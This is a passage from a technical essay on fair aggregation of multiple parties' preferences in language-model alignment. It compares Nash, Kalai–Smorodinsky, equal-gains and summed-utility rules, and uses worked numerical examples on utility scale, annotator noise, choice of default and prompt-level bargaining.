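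The logistic curve is also an assumption. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a more general model in which the choice probability can be any increasing function of the utility difference, as long as the function treats the two responses alike. Suppose someone picks the better response 73.1% of the time in one pair and 99.3% of the time in another. With the logistic curve, the second utility gap is five times the first, but with normally distributed errors it is four times the first.

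If A beats B and B beats C 73.1% of the time each, the logistic model predicts that A beats C 88.1% of the time, and the normal model predicts 89.1%. A developer could test which curve is right with further comparisons, but would need thousands of judgements of the same pairs to detect a difference this small. So even the ratio between two of one party's utility gaps, which the Nash solution relies on, depends partly on the assumed curve.

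### A careful judge and an intense one

Suppose Ana and Ben each compare a blunt answer with a tactful one, and their utilities share a common unit. Ana prefers the blunt answer by 1 unit, and her noise scale is 0.5. Ben prefers the tactful answer by 4 units, and his noise scale is 2. Each picks their preferred answer 88% of the time, so the fitted utility gap is 2 for both. No number of such choices would reveal that Ben cares four times as much as Ana.

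If Ben is tired and his noise scale rises to 4, he picks the tactful answer only 73% of the time and his fitted gap falls to 1. The sum of the learned utilities then favours the blunt answer by 2 to 1, even though the sum of the true utilities favours the tactful answer by 4 to 1.

Now suppose the default is a third answer, which each of them likes exactly as much as the other's favourite. The equal-gains rule gives the blunt answer 80% of the time with the true utilities, but only 33% of the time with the learned ones. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions choose each person's favourite half the time in both cases. They avoid the error only because they do not depend on how much Ana and Ben care relative to each other.

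The missing unit matters only when a developer combines several parties' scores. For a single party, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives limits on what a policy can achieve with a fixed number of noisy comparisons, and these limits depend on the noise relative to the spread of the true rewards rather than on their absolute unit.

There is some evidence that annotators differ in how noisy their choices are. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored responses from language models. They converted the scores into 42,306 pairwise choices, then fitted one reward function for everyone and a multiplier that depends on the annotator's characteristics. The multiplier plays the role of 1/τ, so a higher multiplier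 means more consistent choices.

Compared with the baseline group in each category, the multiplier was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 and 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models. It was 0.08 lower for people who were unsure whether they had used one directly, and 0.01 higher for fluent English speakers. If a baseline annotator has a multiplier of 1 and picks the better of two responses 73% of the time, an otherwise similar annotator aged 55 to 64 would pick it 78% of the time.

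Liu and colleagues interpret the multiplier as rationality, but it could also reflect intensity, since older annotators may care more about the answers. It could also reflect disagreement, because the model has only one reward function, and a group with unusual tastes will often choose against the shared scores and appear less rational than it is. Even with a shared reward function, Liu and colleagues have to fix one coefficient in the multiplier, because doubling every multiplier and halving every reward would fit the data equally well.

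Noise also depends on how the developer asks the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of driving in a simple game. They tried to make people's choices follow a particular preference model more closely without changing what people wanted. Training people to follow the model worked well within the game, while rewording the question had significant effects only in some settings. If the same holds for text, a party whose annotators were better trained could end up with larger learned utilities, and so more influence when utilities are summed.

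Inconsistent choices also do not always mean a weak preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations range from stable preferences to responses with no underlying preference. Someone choosing between two medical answers may have a great deal at stake but be unable to tell which is correct. Their choices will split almost evenly, and the reward model will score the two answers almost equally, as if the difference hardly mattered.

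### Unidentified, incomparable or imprecise

People who object to adding learned utilities because they have "no common scale" could mean any of three different things.

They may mean that the data do not identify the scale. This is true of pairwise choices, which reveal only u/τ, and more choices of the same kind will not separate u from τ. But Ben's stronger preference may still be real, and other evidence may reveal it. Until then, a rule whose outcome changes with the unit depends on something the developer doesn't know, which is a reason to use the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

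Utilities may not be comparable even when each person's scale is known. Suppose we learn that Ana would pay $1 for her favourite answer and Ben would pay $4 for his. Even if both amounts are exact, we can't tell from them whether a dollar matters as much to Ana as to Ben. Someone who thinks this question has no answer has a permanent reason to prefer a scale-invariant rule.

A developer can still adopt a convention, such as treating each person's choice noise as the common unit. Two utility gaps then count as equal if the two people detect them equally reliably, and adding Bradley–Terry scores across people becomes legitimate by definition. But this convention gives the most influence to the people who choose most consistently, which the developer would have to defend.

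A third possibility is that the utilities are comparable but the developer can measure the conversion rate only roughly. This supports using the sum or the equal-gains rule and measuring the rate better. In the running example, A has the largest sum when party 2's units count for little, B when they count for a lot, and C in between. Suppose the developer thinks that one of party 2's units is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 8 of party 1's. The expected totals are then 10 for A, 17 for B and 18.75 for C, so the developer should choose C, even though it would not have the largest sum at either rate.

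Imprecise measurement alone therefore does not justify ignoring the scale. A supporter of the Nash solution can reply that rough estimates are easy to manipulate, but this practical objection weakens as the estimates become more reliable.

### How a constant turns Nash welfare into the sum

A rule that is invariant to scale can still depend on an arbitrary zero. Nash welfare has no disagreement point, and Zhong and colleagues keep its utilities positive by adding the same constant, C₀, to every party's scores. C₀ must exceed their model's limit on how negative a score can be, and their performance guarantees hold only for the constant chosen.

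We can see the effect by adding a constant c to both parties' utilities in the running example. If the policy answers with A with probability s and with C otherwise, Nash welfare ranks policies by

(6 + 4s + c) × (3 − 3s + c).

This product is largest at s = (c − 6)/24 if that number lies between 0 and 1. The table gives the chosen policy and its value to each party before the constant is added.

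| Constant c | Policy chosen | Utility to party 1 | Utility to party 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | C | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 75% C, 25% A | 7 | 2.25 |
| 18 | 50% C, 50% A | 8 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 25% C, 75% A | 9 | 0.75 |
| 30 or more | A | 10 | 0 |

When c reaches 30, maximizing Nash welfare gives the same choice as maximizing the sum, and party 2 gains nothing. If the policy must always give the same answer, it switches directly from C to A once c exceeds 18.

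The same weighting that makes the Nash solution scale invariant causes this. Each party's weight is 1 divided by its utility, which now includes the constant c. With no constant, party 2's weight at C is twice party 1's. With a constant of 30, the shifted utilities at A are 40 and 30, so party 2's weight is only 1.33 times party 1's, the ratio at which A and C tie. As c grows, the two weights become almost equal and the rule approaches the plain sum.

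A developer who is unsure how low the scores can go has a technical reason to choose a large constant. But a larger constant moves the policy towards maximizing the sum of the scores, which the developer may have chosen Nash welfare to avoid.

Constants that differ between parties cause another problem. If the developer fits a separate reward model to each party, each model has its own arbitrary zero. Suppose party 1's scores are all 20 points too high and party 2's are unchanged. Nash welfare then selects B two thirds of the time and C one third, and party 1's true utility falls from 6 to 2 because its high scores make it look well off already.

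Measuring utility as a gain over a fixed benchmark policy removes the constant. The developer scores the benchmark's responses with the same reward model used for the candidate policies, then subtracts the benchmark's expected reward from each candidate's. Any constant appears in both averages and cancels, even if it differs between parties or prompts. The developer should use the same sample of prompts for both averages, because otherwise differences in b(x) between the samples will look like gains or losses. The developer also needs to rescore the benchmark after refitting the reward model. Setting the disagreement point to a fixed number such as zero does not remove the constant, because that number does not shift with the scores.

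### One multiplier for each party, but not for each prompt

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a person's preferences among whole language models. If these preferences satisfy the usual conditions for expected utility, they determine the person's scores except for one positive multiplier and a separate constant for each prompt. Changing the multiplier or the constants does not affect the Nash solution with a disagreement point, so the solution would depend only on information that such preferences contain.

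Comparisons between responses to the same prompt contain less information. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two models, one better on a first prompt and the other better on a second. Two people can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which model is better overall, because they weight the prompts differently. If the data record only which response won, both people produce the same data, so no algorithm can always select the model each person prefers.

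The Bradley–Terry model fills this gap by assuming that a party's noise is the same on every prompt. Under that assumption, a party that chooses more consistently on one prompt must care more about it. If the noise varies between prompts, the learned scores have a different multiplier on each prompt, and scale invariance does not correct for this.

In the earlier example with two equally common prompts, party 1 values its favourite answers at 9 and 1, and party 2 values its own at 5 on both. The Nash solution used party 1's favourite answer on the first prompt and party 2's on the second, for totals of 9 for party 1 and 5 for party 2.

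Now suppose that the answers to the first prompt are long and technical, so party 1's noise scale is 18 on that prompt and 1 on the second. Party 2's noise scale is 1 on both. Party 1's learned utilities are then 0.5 and 1, and the Nash solution switches to party 2's answer on the first prompt and party 1's on the second. The parties' true totals become 1 and 5, so party 1 loses 8 units and party 2 gains nothing. A coin toss on each prompt would give each party a total of 5, which is better for party 1 and no worse for party 2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes a similar error, because it also gives party 2's answer every time on the first prompt.

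Choice rates are especially uninformative about large differences. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. In both cases almost everyone would choose the corrected version, so a Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as about equally important. They also point out that preference datasets usually contain only one judgement of each pair, so a developer can't observe its choice rate.

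### Measuring the strength of a preference

Developers can collect more than choices, and several recent methods try to measure how strong a preference is. Some of them help compare the strength of one person's preferences across prompts, but comparing strength between people is harder.

Ratings are the most direct approach, but people use rating scales differently. One person may rate nearly everything between 60 and 80, while another uses the whole range from 0 to 100. *PEBS* (2026) estimates a multiplier and an offset for each rater, then moves them towards the group average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is the variance between raters divided by the sum of that variance and the estimate's error variance. For example, if the variance between raters is 0.04 and the error variance is 0.12, the weight is 25%. This makes ratings easier to pool, but it treats differences in how people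 use the scale as calibration errors, so someone who gives extreme ratings because they feel strongly gets the same correction as someone who just likes extreme numbers.

Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Five labellers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing between the two responses. One example was valued at 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures, and another at 0.13 for replacing an explanation of the term "nuclear family" with a slightly more formal one. No money changed hands, so these amounts may differ from what people would really pay.

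Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the stated amounts captured trade-offs between prompts by asking labellers which of two models they preferred overall, using pairs that differed on only three prompts. They compared training on the amounts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains the policy directly on choices. Across 401 cases, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about intensity that choices miss.

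The experiment does not show that one person's amounts are comparable with another's. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation because they consider the multiplier arbitrary. That is reasonable for their purpose of serving only the developer's preferences. With several parties, however, it imposes the equal-variance convention, which removes differences in how much people care as well as differences in wealth.

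Response times can also indicate how strong a preference is, because people often decide faster when they have a clear preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) sorts comparisons by response time and trains the reward model to predict larger utility gaps for faster choices. Because some annotators are generally faster than others, it sorts comparisons only within groups where times are comparable, such as the choices of one annotator. On simulated data that included differences in speed, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

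Kaufmann and colleagues' method uses only the order of the response times within each group. If one annotator took twice as long over every comparison, the training data would be the same. This makes the method robust, but also unable to show whether one annotator cares more than another.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the response times themselves, through the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, h for the first response or −h for the second. The evidence moves at an average rate v, which equals the difference in utility between the two responses. The person chooses the first response with probability σ(2hv), so choices alone reveal only the product of h and v.

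For example, someone with h = 1 and v = 1 and someone with h = 2 and v = 0.5 both pick their preferred response 88% of the time. Their average decision time is (h/v) × tanh(hv), which is 0.76 for the first person and 3.05 for the second. The times therefore show that the second person has a weaker preference (lower v) and is more cautious (higher h).

Echenique and colleagues use this relationship to estimate a population's average utility from anonymous choices and response times. They assume that everyone has the same threshold, and compare this to assuming a common level of noise in the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who knows which party made each choice could weaken this assumption by estimating a separate threshold for each party.

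The drift-diffusion model assumes that the evidence is equally noisy for everyone. If Ben's speed of evidence accumulation, threshold and noise are all four times Ana's, his choices and response times will follow the same pattern as hers. Response times can separate a strong preference from a cautious decision, but they measure the preference only relative to the person's internal noise.

Echenique and colleagues' test on real data does not settle the matter. They used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. Preferences estimated with response times had a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.993–0.994 for those estimated from choices alone. But cosine similarity ignores the overall scale and compares only the relative importance of the amount and the delay. The target was also an average of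 separate Bradley–Terry estimates for each participant, so it too depended on each person's noise. In any case, standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times.

Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work could infer utilities from choices among lotteries, which is how Nash defined them. In the example with two prompts, party 1 should be indifferent between getting its favourite answer on the second prompt for certain and having a one-in-nine chance of getting it on the first. This indifference point would reveal the 9-to-1 ratio between the party's stakes on the two prompts without assuming equal noise on both, and would prevent the error in the Nash solution. It would not reveal the overall size of those stakes, because a party with ten times as much at stake on both prompts would be indifferent at the same odds.

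## Which default the gains are counted from

Subtracting the utility of a fixed policy removes the arbitrary zero from a party's learned scores, but the developer still has to choose that policy. In the running example it was the reference policy, with utilities (0, 0). If the model had instead given response A 40% of the time before preference training, and R otherwise, the disagreement point would be (4, 0), with the same feasible set.

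The Nash solution moves from (6, 3) to (7, 2.25), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from (6.52, 2.61) to about (7.45, 1.91), and the equal-gains solution from (3.43, 3.43) to about (6.57, 2.57). All three give more to party 1, which the new default already favours, and less to party 2. The point with the largest sum stays at A because it does not depend on the default.

### How each rule responds

How much a higher default helps party 1 depends on the rule. Under the Nash rule, party 1 gets nothing extra until its default utility reaches 2, because the solution stays at corner C. After that, it gets half a unit for each unit added to its default. Under equal gains, party 1's utility rises from the start, by 0.86 per unit until the solution reaches C and by 0.57 per unit after that. A small bias in the default can therefore do harm under one rule but not another.

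The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes because party 1 starts from a higher point and because party 2's entry in the ideal point falls from 4 to 3.33. That entry falls because outcomes that leave party 1 below 4 are now excluded. Under Han and colleagues' version of the ideal point, which does not exclude those outcomes, party 2 would get 2.12 instead of 1.91.

William Thomson's *Monotonicity of Bargaining Solutions with Respect to the Disagreement Point* (1987) studies how the bargaining outcome changes when the disagreement point changes. Under all three rules, a party never loses when its own disagreement utility rises and everyone else's stays the same. If there are only two parties, the other party cannot gain.

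With three parties, raising one party's default can also benefit another party whose default stays the same. Suppose one response is worth (1, 0, 1) and another (0, 1, 0), so parties 1 and 3 prefer the same response. From a default of (0, 0, 0), the Nash solution gives the first response 67% of the time. If party 1's default rises to 0.5, this becomes 79%, which also benefits party 3. Under the same change, maximising the smallest fraction of possible gains raises the first response's share from 50% to 75%. Requiring strictly equal gains would instead cut party 3's utility from 0.5 to 0.25, but only by wasting utility that party 3 could have had without reducing the others' utility.

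Updating the default during a project can also change the solution. If the new default lies halfway between the old one and the agreement, the Nash and equal-gains solutions stay the same, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves slightly, to (6.44, 2.67) in the running example, because the ideal point changes.

### The candidates compared

The table shows where each rule ends up from six possible defaults. The values for a refusal and for separate models are assumptions.

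| Default | Value of the default | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | (0, 0) | (6, 3) | (6.52, 2.61) | (3.43, 3.43) |
| Refusal to answer | (−2, 2) | (5, 3.17) | (4.13, 3.31) | (0, 4) |
| Average of the four responses | (4, 1.75) | (6, 3) | (6.33, 2.75) | (5.36, 3.11) |
| Lottery over the parties' favourites | (5, 2) | (6.17, 2.88) | (6.4, 2.7) | (6, 3) |
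| Each party's worst outcome | (0, 0) | (6, 3) | (6.52, 2.61) | (3.43, 3.43) |
| Separate models | (8, 1) | (8.33, 1.25) | (8.33, 1.25) | (8.29, 1.29) |

When the default is already close to the frontier, as in the last row, the three rules pick nearly the same outcome because little gain is left to divide. The choice of default then determines almost entirely which outcome they pick.

### The reference policy and a refusal

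The reference policy is always feasible, even under a tight cap on divergence, since its divergence from itself is zero. A developer can estimate its value to each party by sampling responses and scoring them with that party's reward model. These scores are relatively trustworthy if annotators judged similar responses. As the default, the reference policy favours parties whose wishes the model already meets, who may be those whose views were common in the pretraining data.

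A default similar to a reference policy is already used in training one network on several tasks. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes a 2022 method by Navon and colleagues in which the tasks bargain over each small change to the network's parameters. The default is to keep the current network, so unlike a fixed reference policy, it changes at every step.

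A refusal is easy to describe, but some parties, including party 2 in the table, would rather have one than a harmful answer. It is therefore not the worst outcome for everyone, unlike Hall and colleagues' power line that accepts nothing. Equalising gains from a refusal selects B, which leaves party 1 no better off than under the reference policy.

If annotators seldom compared refusals with answers, the reward model's score for a refusal is a guess. If the reference policy refuses only 1% of the time, a policy that always refuses has a KL divergence of 4.6 from it, which may exceed the cap.

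Outside language models, saying no is often the natural default. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, test several decision rules on loan applications involving a bank, an applicant and a regulator. The system can grant the loan, a smaller one or nothing. If granting nothing is the default, the bank can block any loan it values less than no loan, however much the applicant and the regulator want it.

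Vineis and colleagues' formulas for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules subtract a disagreement payoff for each party, but the paper does not report the values used. This makes the results hard to interpret. If all the disagreement payoffs were zero, the Nash rule would always make the same choice as proportional fairness, which they test as a separate rule.

### Averages and lotteries

*Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) studies how to assign scarce products to shoppers whose AI agents report what they want. A shopper's default is their average utility over all the products, which is what they could expect from a random assignment. The equivalent for a language model is to pick a response at random from a fixed list. This policy is feasible if it stays within the cap on divergence, and its value is the average of the learned scores.

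The result depends on who writes the list of responses. Adding a near-copy of A to the four responses moves the average from (4, 1.75) to (5.2, 1.4), and the Nash solution moves from (6, 3) to (6.67, 2.5). Party 1 gains even though the model can do nothing new. The developer cannot avoid this problem by including every possible text, because nearly all possible texts are gibberish.

The baseline in Han and colleagues' income study, one average estimate for everyone, is not neutral either. When groups have different means, a common estimate is more accurate for the larger group because its members have more influence on the overall mean. The smaller group therefore starts with a larger error, which weakens its bargaining position.

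A lottery over favourites, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, follows each party's best policy with equal probability. It does not depend on the units of utility or on how many near-copies a list of responses contains, and it is feasible whenever the favourites are. To estimate the lottery's value, the developer has to train a policy for each party, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires much the same work.

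If the default is a lottery over the parties' favourite responses, an extreme favourite can lower everyone else's default. Suppose the model could also give a response worth (20, −5). This would become party 1's favourite, and the lottery would be worth (10, −0.5). The Nash solution from this default is about (11.06, 0.11), compared with (6, 3) when the reference policy is the default. Party 2 ends up with almost nothing because party 1's favourite harms it. Excluding favourites that leave someone worse off than the reference policy would prevent this, but then the reference policy is also serving as a default.

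### Each party's worst outcome

Engineers who balance several design goals often measure gains from the worst values. *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) describes a standard choice, the nadir point, which combines the worst value of each objective on the Pareto frontier. In the running example, this point matches the reference policy's utilities. If the response worth (20, −5) is available, the nadir point becomes (0, −5), which no policy achieves.

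The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution computed from that nadir gives party 2 only about 0.03, compared with 2.47 when the reference policy is the default. Party 2 loses because one of the responses would be very bad for it. A party worried about dangerous answers could get less influence because of that worry. The nadir also depends on extreme scores, which a reward model estimates poorly.

Binois and colleagues propose replacing utilities with ranks, which makes the worst outcome the bottom rank for every party. With a finite list of options, the developer chooses the one whose worst rank from any party is best. In the running example this is C, which both parties rank second. No one has to estimate how bad the worst option is, but the ranks don't reflect the size of each gain, and they depend on which options the developer samples.

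### Separate models

If parties cannot agree on a shared model, each might train its own. A developer could score each party's model with that party's reward model to estimate what the party would get without an agreement. This default favours parties with more data, money or technical skill. In the table, party 1 can reach 8 alone and party 2 only 1, so even the equal-gains rule gives party 1 more than 8.

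A shared model may also be unable to achieve the default pair of utilities. If party 2's own model were worth 2, the default would be (8, 2), but a shared policy can give party 2 at most 1.5 while party 1 gets 8. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) requires the Nash problem to have a feasible outcome that gives every party at least its fallback, and no policy here does that.

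A version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still gives a solution. If the ideal point remains (10, 4), the line through it and the default meets the frontier at about (7.71, 1.71). Both parties fall short of their defaults by 14% of the distance from the default to the ideal point. Binois and colleagues note that an over-optimistic default can make the fractions negative in this way. Although the loss is shared evenly, both parties would be better off with their own models, so they have little reason to share one.

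The default can also be the outcome the parties would reach if each controlled part of one model and pursued its own interests. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) uses this kind of default for training with several objectives. It first finds a competitive equilibrium among the objectives, then takes the losses there as the default and looks for an improvement on all of them. Binois and colleagues point out that someone must first divide the decision variables among the players. For a language model, that would mean deciding which parameters or prompts each party controls, and whoever decided would influence the default.

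### Threats

If parties can influence the default, they have a reason to make it bad for one another. Nash analysed this in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his model, each party first commits to a threat, an action it must carry out if the two fail to agree. The threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties receive the Nash solution for that point. Each party therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the final agreement.

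Suppose two parties can divide 10 units in any way. Under the Nash solution, party 1 gets

(10 + d₁ − d₂) / 2.

Lowering party 2's fallback by one unit helps party 1 as much as raising party 1's own fallback by one unit. A threat that would leave party 1 one unit worse off and party 2 three units worse off raises party 1's share from 5 to 6. Party 1 never has to carry out the threat if they agree, but party 2 has to believe that party 1 would.

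A developer could create the same incentive by accident. Suppose the default is a lottery over responses that the parties nominate. If party 1 nominates A and party 2 nominates B, the default is (5, 2) and the Nash solution gives party 1 about 6.17. Now suppose another response is worth (8, −4). Party 1 likes it less than A, but nominating it changes the default to (4, 0), which raises party 1's utility under the Nash solution to 7. Party 1 would also gain from this nomination under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules. Party 2 has a similar reason to nominate something that party 1 dislikes.

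These nominations could do real damage if the developer ever had to use the default. Han and colleagues require the default to be fixed before bargaining begins, which removes the incentive to make such nominations if the parties also have no control over how the default is chosen. The reference policy meets this requirement if its training was finished before anyone knew it would be the default. Later versions may not meet it if parties can influence their training data.

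### Parties who cannot gain

Bargaining theory normally assumes that some agreement would benefit everyone, and Han and colleagues likewise assume that every group can do better than the baseline. With many parties, a developer can't be sure this is true, and the rules fail in different ways when it is false.

Suppose a third party is indifferent among all four responses in the running example. Its gain is always zero, so every policy has a product of zero and the Nash rule cannot choose between them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky fraction for this party is zero divided by zero. The strict equal-gains rule requires the other two to gain nothing as well. The developer can solve all three problems by leaving the party out of the calculation, since no choice affects it. Applying leximin to the gains has the same effect, because the lowest gain is always zero and leximin then raises the others.

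A party that already has what it wants is harder to accommodate. Suppose the third party's utility is 0 under R and B, −1 under C and −2 under A, so it can only lose from a change. If the developer guarantees that nobody falls below the default, only R, B and mixtures of the two remain. The guarantee lets the third party veto every policy that would help party 1, and the best remaining option, B, gives party 1 nothing.

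Allowing limited losses weakens the veto. If the third party may lose up to 0.5, the model can mix B and C equally, which gives the first two parties 3 and 3.5. But bargaining theory provides no basis for choosing 0.5, and the developer can no longer promise that no one will be worse off than before.

Aldridge gives examples in which no fixed assignment helps everyone. In one, three shoppers compete for three products, and all of them like the third product least. Whoever receives it does worse than under a random assignment. A lottery can help all three on average because they differ in how much they prefer the first product to the second. In this lottery, shopper 1 gets the first product 64% of the time and the third otherwise, while shopper 2 gets the second product 68% of the time and the third otherwise. The lottery never gives both of them the third product, and shopper 3 gets whichever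 product is left. Compared with a random assignment, the three shoppers gain 3.17, 0.12 and 0.33 on average, respectively.

The problem is common in Aldridge's simulations. Her method reduces each shopper's wishes and each product's features to a single score, then checks whether any assignment would give everyone a gain according to those scores. Such an assignment existed in only 22 of 100 random markets with ten shoppers and ten products. Measured by their full preferences, 15.6% of shoppers ended up below their default under her method, compared with 50.3% under random assignment.

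To compare assignments that leave someone with a loss, Aldridge replaces every gain below 0.01 with 0.01 before multiplying. This keeps the product positive, but it treats a loss of 16 like a loss of 0.1. With two parties, gains of 300 and −16 would score 3, while gains of 1.5 and 1.5 would score 2.25. The fixed minimum also makes the ranking depend on the units of utility. Aldridge therefore reports both the product and the number of shoppers left below their default, and a developer who used such a minimum would need to do the same.

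### A default on the frontier

If the default is on the Pareto frontier, any rule that protects everyone from loss has to keep it, however unequal it is. For example, if the default were A, the outcome would be A and party 2 would get nothing.

This can happen when everyone wants the same scarce thing. If Aldridge's shoppers all valued every product identically, their gains over a random assignment would add up to zero, so no shopper could gain unless another lost. A lottery could not help, because a random assignment would already be efficient.

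A developer could also put the default on the frontier by using a model that has already had preference training. Han and colleagues advise against any default that is itself a compromise, including a predictor fitted to everyone's pooled data. The distance from such a default to a group's best result no longer measures the total possible gain, and a group that is happy with the earlier compromise has no reason to bargain. Han and colleagues do allow an existing model as the default if it had access to less information and clearly represents the situation before the change.

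Their argument is a good reason not to use the pooled model to measure fairness. But that model is still relevant if the developer would release it whenever bargaining failed, because it is what the parties would then get.

### Hypothetical and actual defaults

Those who favour a hypothetical default argue that nobody earned their position under the actual one. If a model serves party 1 well because more people with party 1's views wrote on the internet, using that model as the default treats an accident of the data as an entitlement. The same objection applies if the current model reflects past discrimination. A fair bargain would then start from a default the parties could accept without knowing whom the model favoured, perhaps a refusal or a lottery that gives each party's favourite acceptable outcome an equal chance.

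No neutral default, in this sense, suits every case. A refusal favours cautious parties, an average favours parties with many acceptable responses on the list, and an equal lottery gives a group of ten the same weight as a group of a million unless the developer changes the probabilities. Han and colleagues say that changing the default defines a different bargaining problem, so testing several defaults can show whether a decision depends on the choice, but not which default is right. In the table, for example, the Nash solution changes little between the average and the lottery over favourites, but changes a great deal if the default is separate models.

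A biased reference policy also still influences the result after the default is changed if the developer keeps the cap on divergence from that policy. Suppose the policy gives A 40% of the time and C 0.5% of the time. The divergence is 0.92 for always giving A and 5.3 for always giving C. With a cap of 1, the model could give A every time but C only about 30% of the time. Counting gains from (0, 0) would not change these limits.

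The case for the actual default is that an agreement has to be better than what the parties would get without it. Suppose the current model gives A 80% of the time and R otherwise, so it is worth (8, 0). The Nash solution counted from the hypothetical default of (0, 0) is (6, 3), which would make party 1 worse off than now. If party 1 can keep using the current model, withdraw its data or move to another provider, it may well do so. Counting from (8, 0) avoids this, but the Nash solution is then (9, 0.75), which gives party 1 even more than it has now.

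A developer can count gains from the hypothetical default and use the actual one to set a minimum for each party. Maximising the product of gains from (0, 0) while giving party 1 at least 8 leads to (8, 1.5). Party 1 has no reason to leave, and party 2 gets twice as much as it would if gains were counted from the current model. Binois and colleagues suggest a different way to include acceptance limits. Their method uses the limits themselves as the disagreement point, which gives a party with a high limit more than the limit requires.

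A party's threat to leave justifies guaranteeing it a minimum only to the extent that it could actually leave. A large customer may have several other models to choose from, while a small language community may have none. If the developer sets minimums only for parties that can leave, the community gets no protection from losses, even though it depends most on the shared model. To protect the community, the developer has to decide separately what it owes people who have no alternative.

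## At what level the bargain is struck, and how well it can be estimated

Even after a developer has chosen a default, the instruction to maximise the product of gains is ambiguous. The developer could multiply the parties' gains from each response and train the policy to give responses with a high product, or could average each party's gain over everything the policy does and then multiply the averages. The Nash solution multiplies averages, because every point in the feasible set is already an average.

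Scoring single responses and choosing a policy can give very different results. Suppose the model cannot give response C from the running example. That leaves A, worth (10, 0), B, worth (0, 4), and the reference response R, worth (0, 0), which is also the default. The product of the two gains is zero for each response, so a developer who scores single responses has no reason to prefer A or B to R. A policy that answers with A with probability p and with B otherwise has average gains of 10p and 4(1 − p). Their product is largest when p is ½, so the Nash solution is to choose between A and B by a fair coin toss, with average gains of (5, 2).

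Fan and colleagues defend scoring each outcome separately. They compare a lottery that gives one of two users a reward of 1 and the other nothing with a certain outcome worth slightly less than 0.5 to both. The lottery has the larger product of average rewards, but every draw leaves one user with nothing, and they don't want to call such a policy fair just because it balances out over many draws. Their argument is persuasive if the model makes a single decision that applies to everyone, such as the wording of a public notice, but less so if it answers many prompts for each party.

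An outcome can also be longer than a single response. Fan and colleagues treat an episode, which may contain many decisions, as one outcome. In one of their examples, an assistant shops for a household whose members like different desserts. If it records whose favourite it bought last week, it can take turns. A language model given only the current prompt cannot do this, although it can randomise.

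### Separate bargains or one joint bargain

A developer can also strike a separate bargain for each prompt. Suppose there are two parties and two prompts, and the default is worth 0 to both parties on each prompt. On prompt 1 the model can give a response worth (4, 0) or one worth (0, 1), and on prompt 2 it can give one worth (1, 0) or one worth (0, 4). The Nash solution for each prompt alone is a coin toss between the two responses, worth (2, 0.5) on prompt 1 and (0.5, 2) on prompt 2, so each party gets 2.5 in total. If the parties bargain over both prompts together, the model gives party 1's preferred response on prompt 1 and party 2's on prompt 2, and each party gets 4.

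The joint bargain does better because each party gives up something it values at 1 for something it values at 4. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the same totals as Nash in both cases. Equal gains loses even more when applied prompt by prompt, giving each party 0.8 on each prompt, or 1.6 in total. Maximizing the sum gives (4, 4) either way, since the policy with the largest total on every prompt also has the largest total overall.

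A joint bargain relies on each party's scale being the same on every prompt. Noisier choices on one prompt can break this assumption, as in the earlier example with technical answers. If each party's choices are five times as noisy on the prompt it cares about most, the utilities of 4 are learned as 0.8, and the joint bargain gives each party the prompt it cares about less, for a true total of 1. Separate bargains would still give each party 2.5, because they don't require comparisons between prompts. If the choices are only three times as noisy, the joint bargain still gives each party the prompt it cares about most.

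Averaging over prompts also ignores who sends them. If party 2 is a group and some of its members send only prompt 1, the joint bargain gives those members nothing, and the compensation on prompt 2 goes to other people. Separate bargains keep every party at or above the default on each prompt, whereas a joint bargain lets a party lose on some prompts if it gains enough on others. A developer who wants some trades across prompts could limit joint bargaining to sets of prompts that the same people send and on which annotators' choices are about equally consistent.

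### When the policy cannot randomise

Mixing policies at random makes the feasible set convex, but some restrictions rule out mixing. Zhong and colleagues prove their guarantees for deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. With one prompt and the possible responses A, B and R, such a policy can reach only three points, and (5, 2) is not one of them. The restriction matters less when there are many prompts. With two equally common prompts that each offer A or B, the model can answer one with A and the other with B, which also averages (5, 2). With 100 such prompts, a deterministic policy can reach 101 evenly spaced points on the line from B to A.

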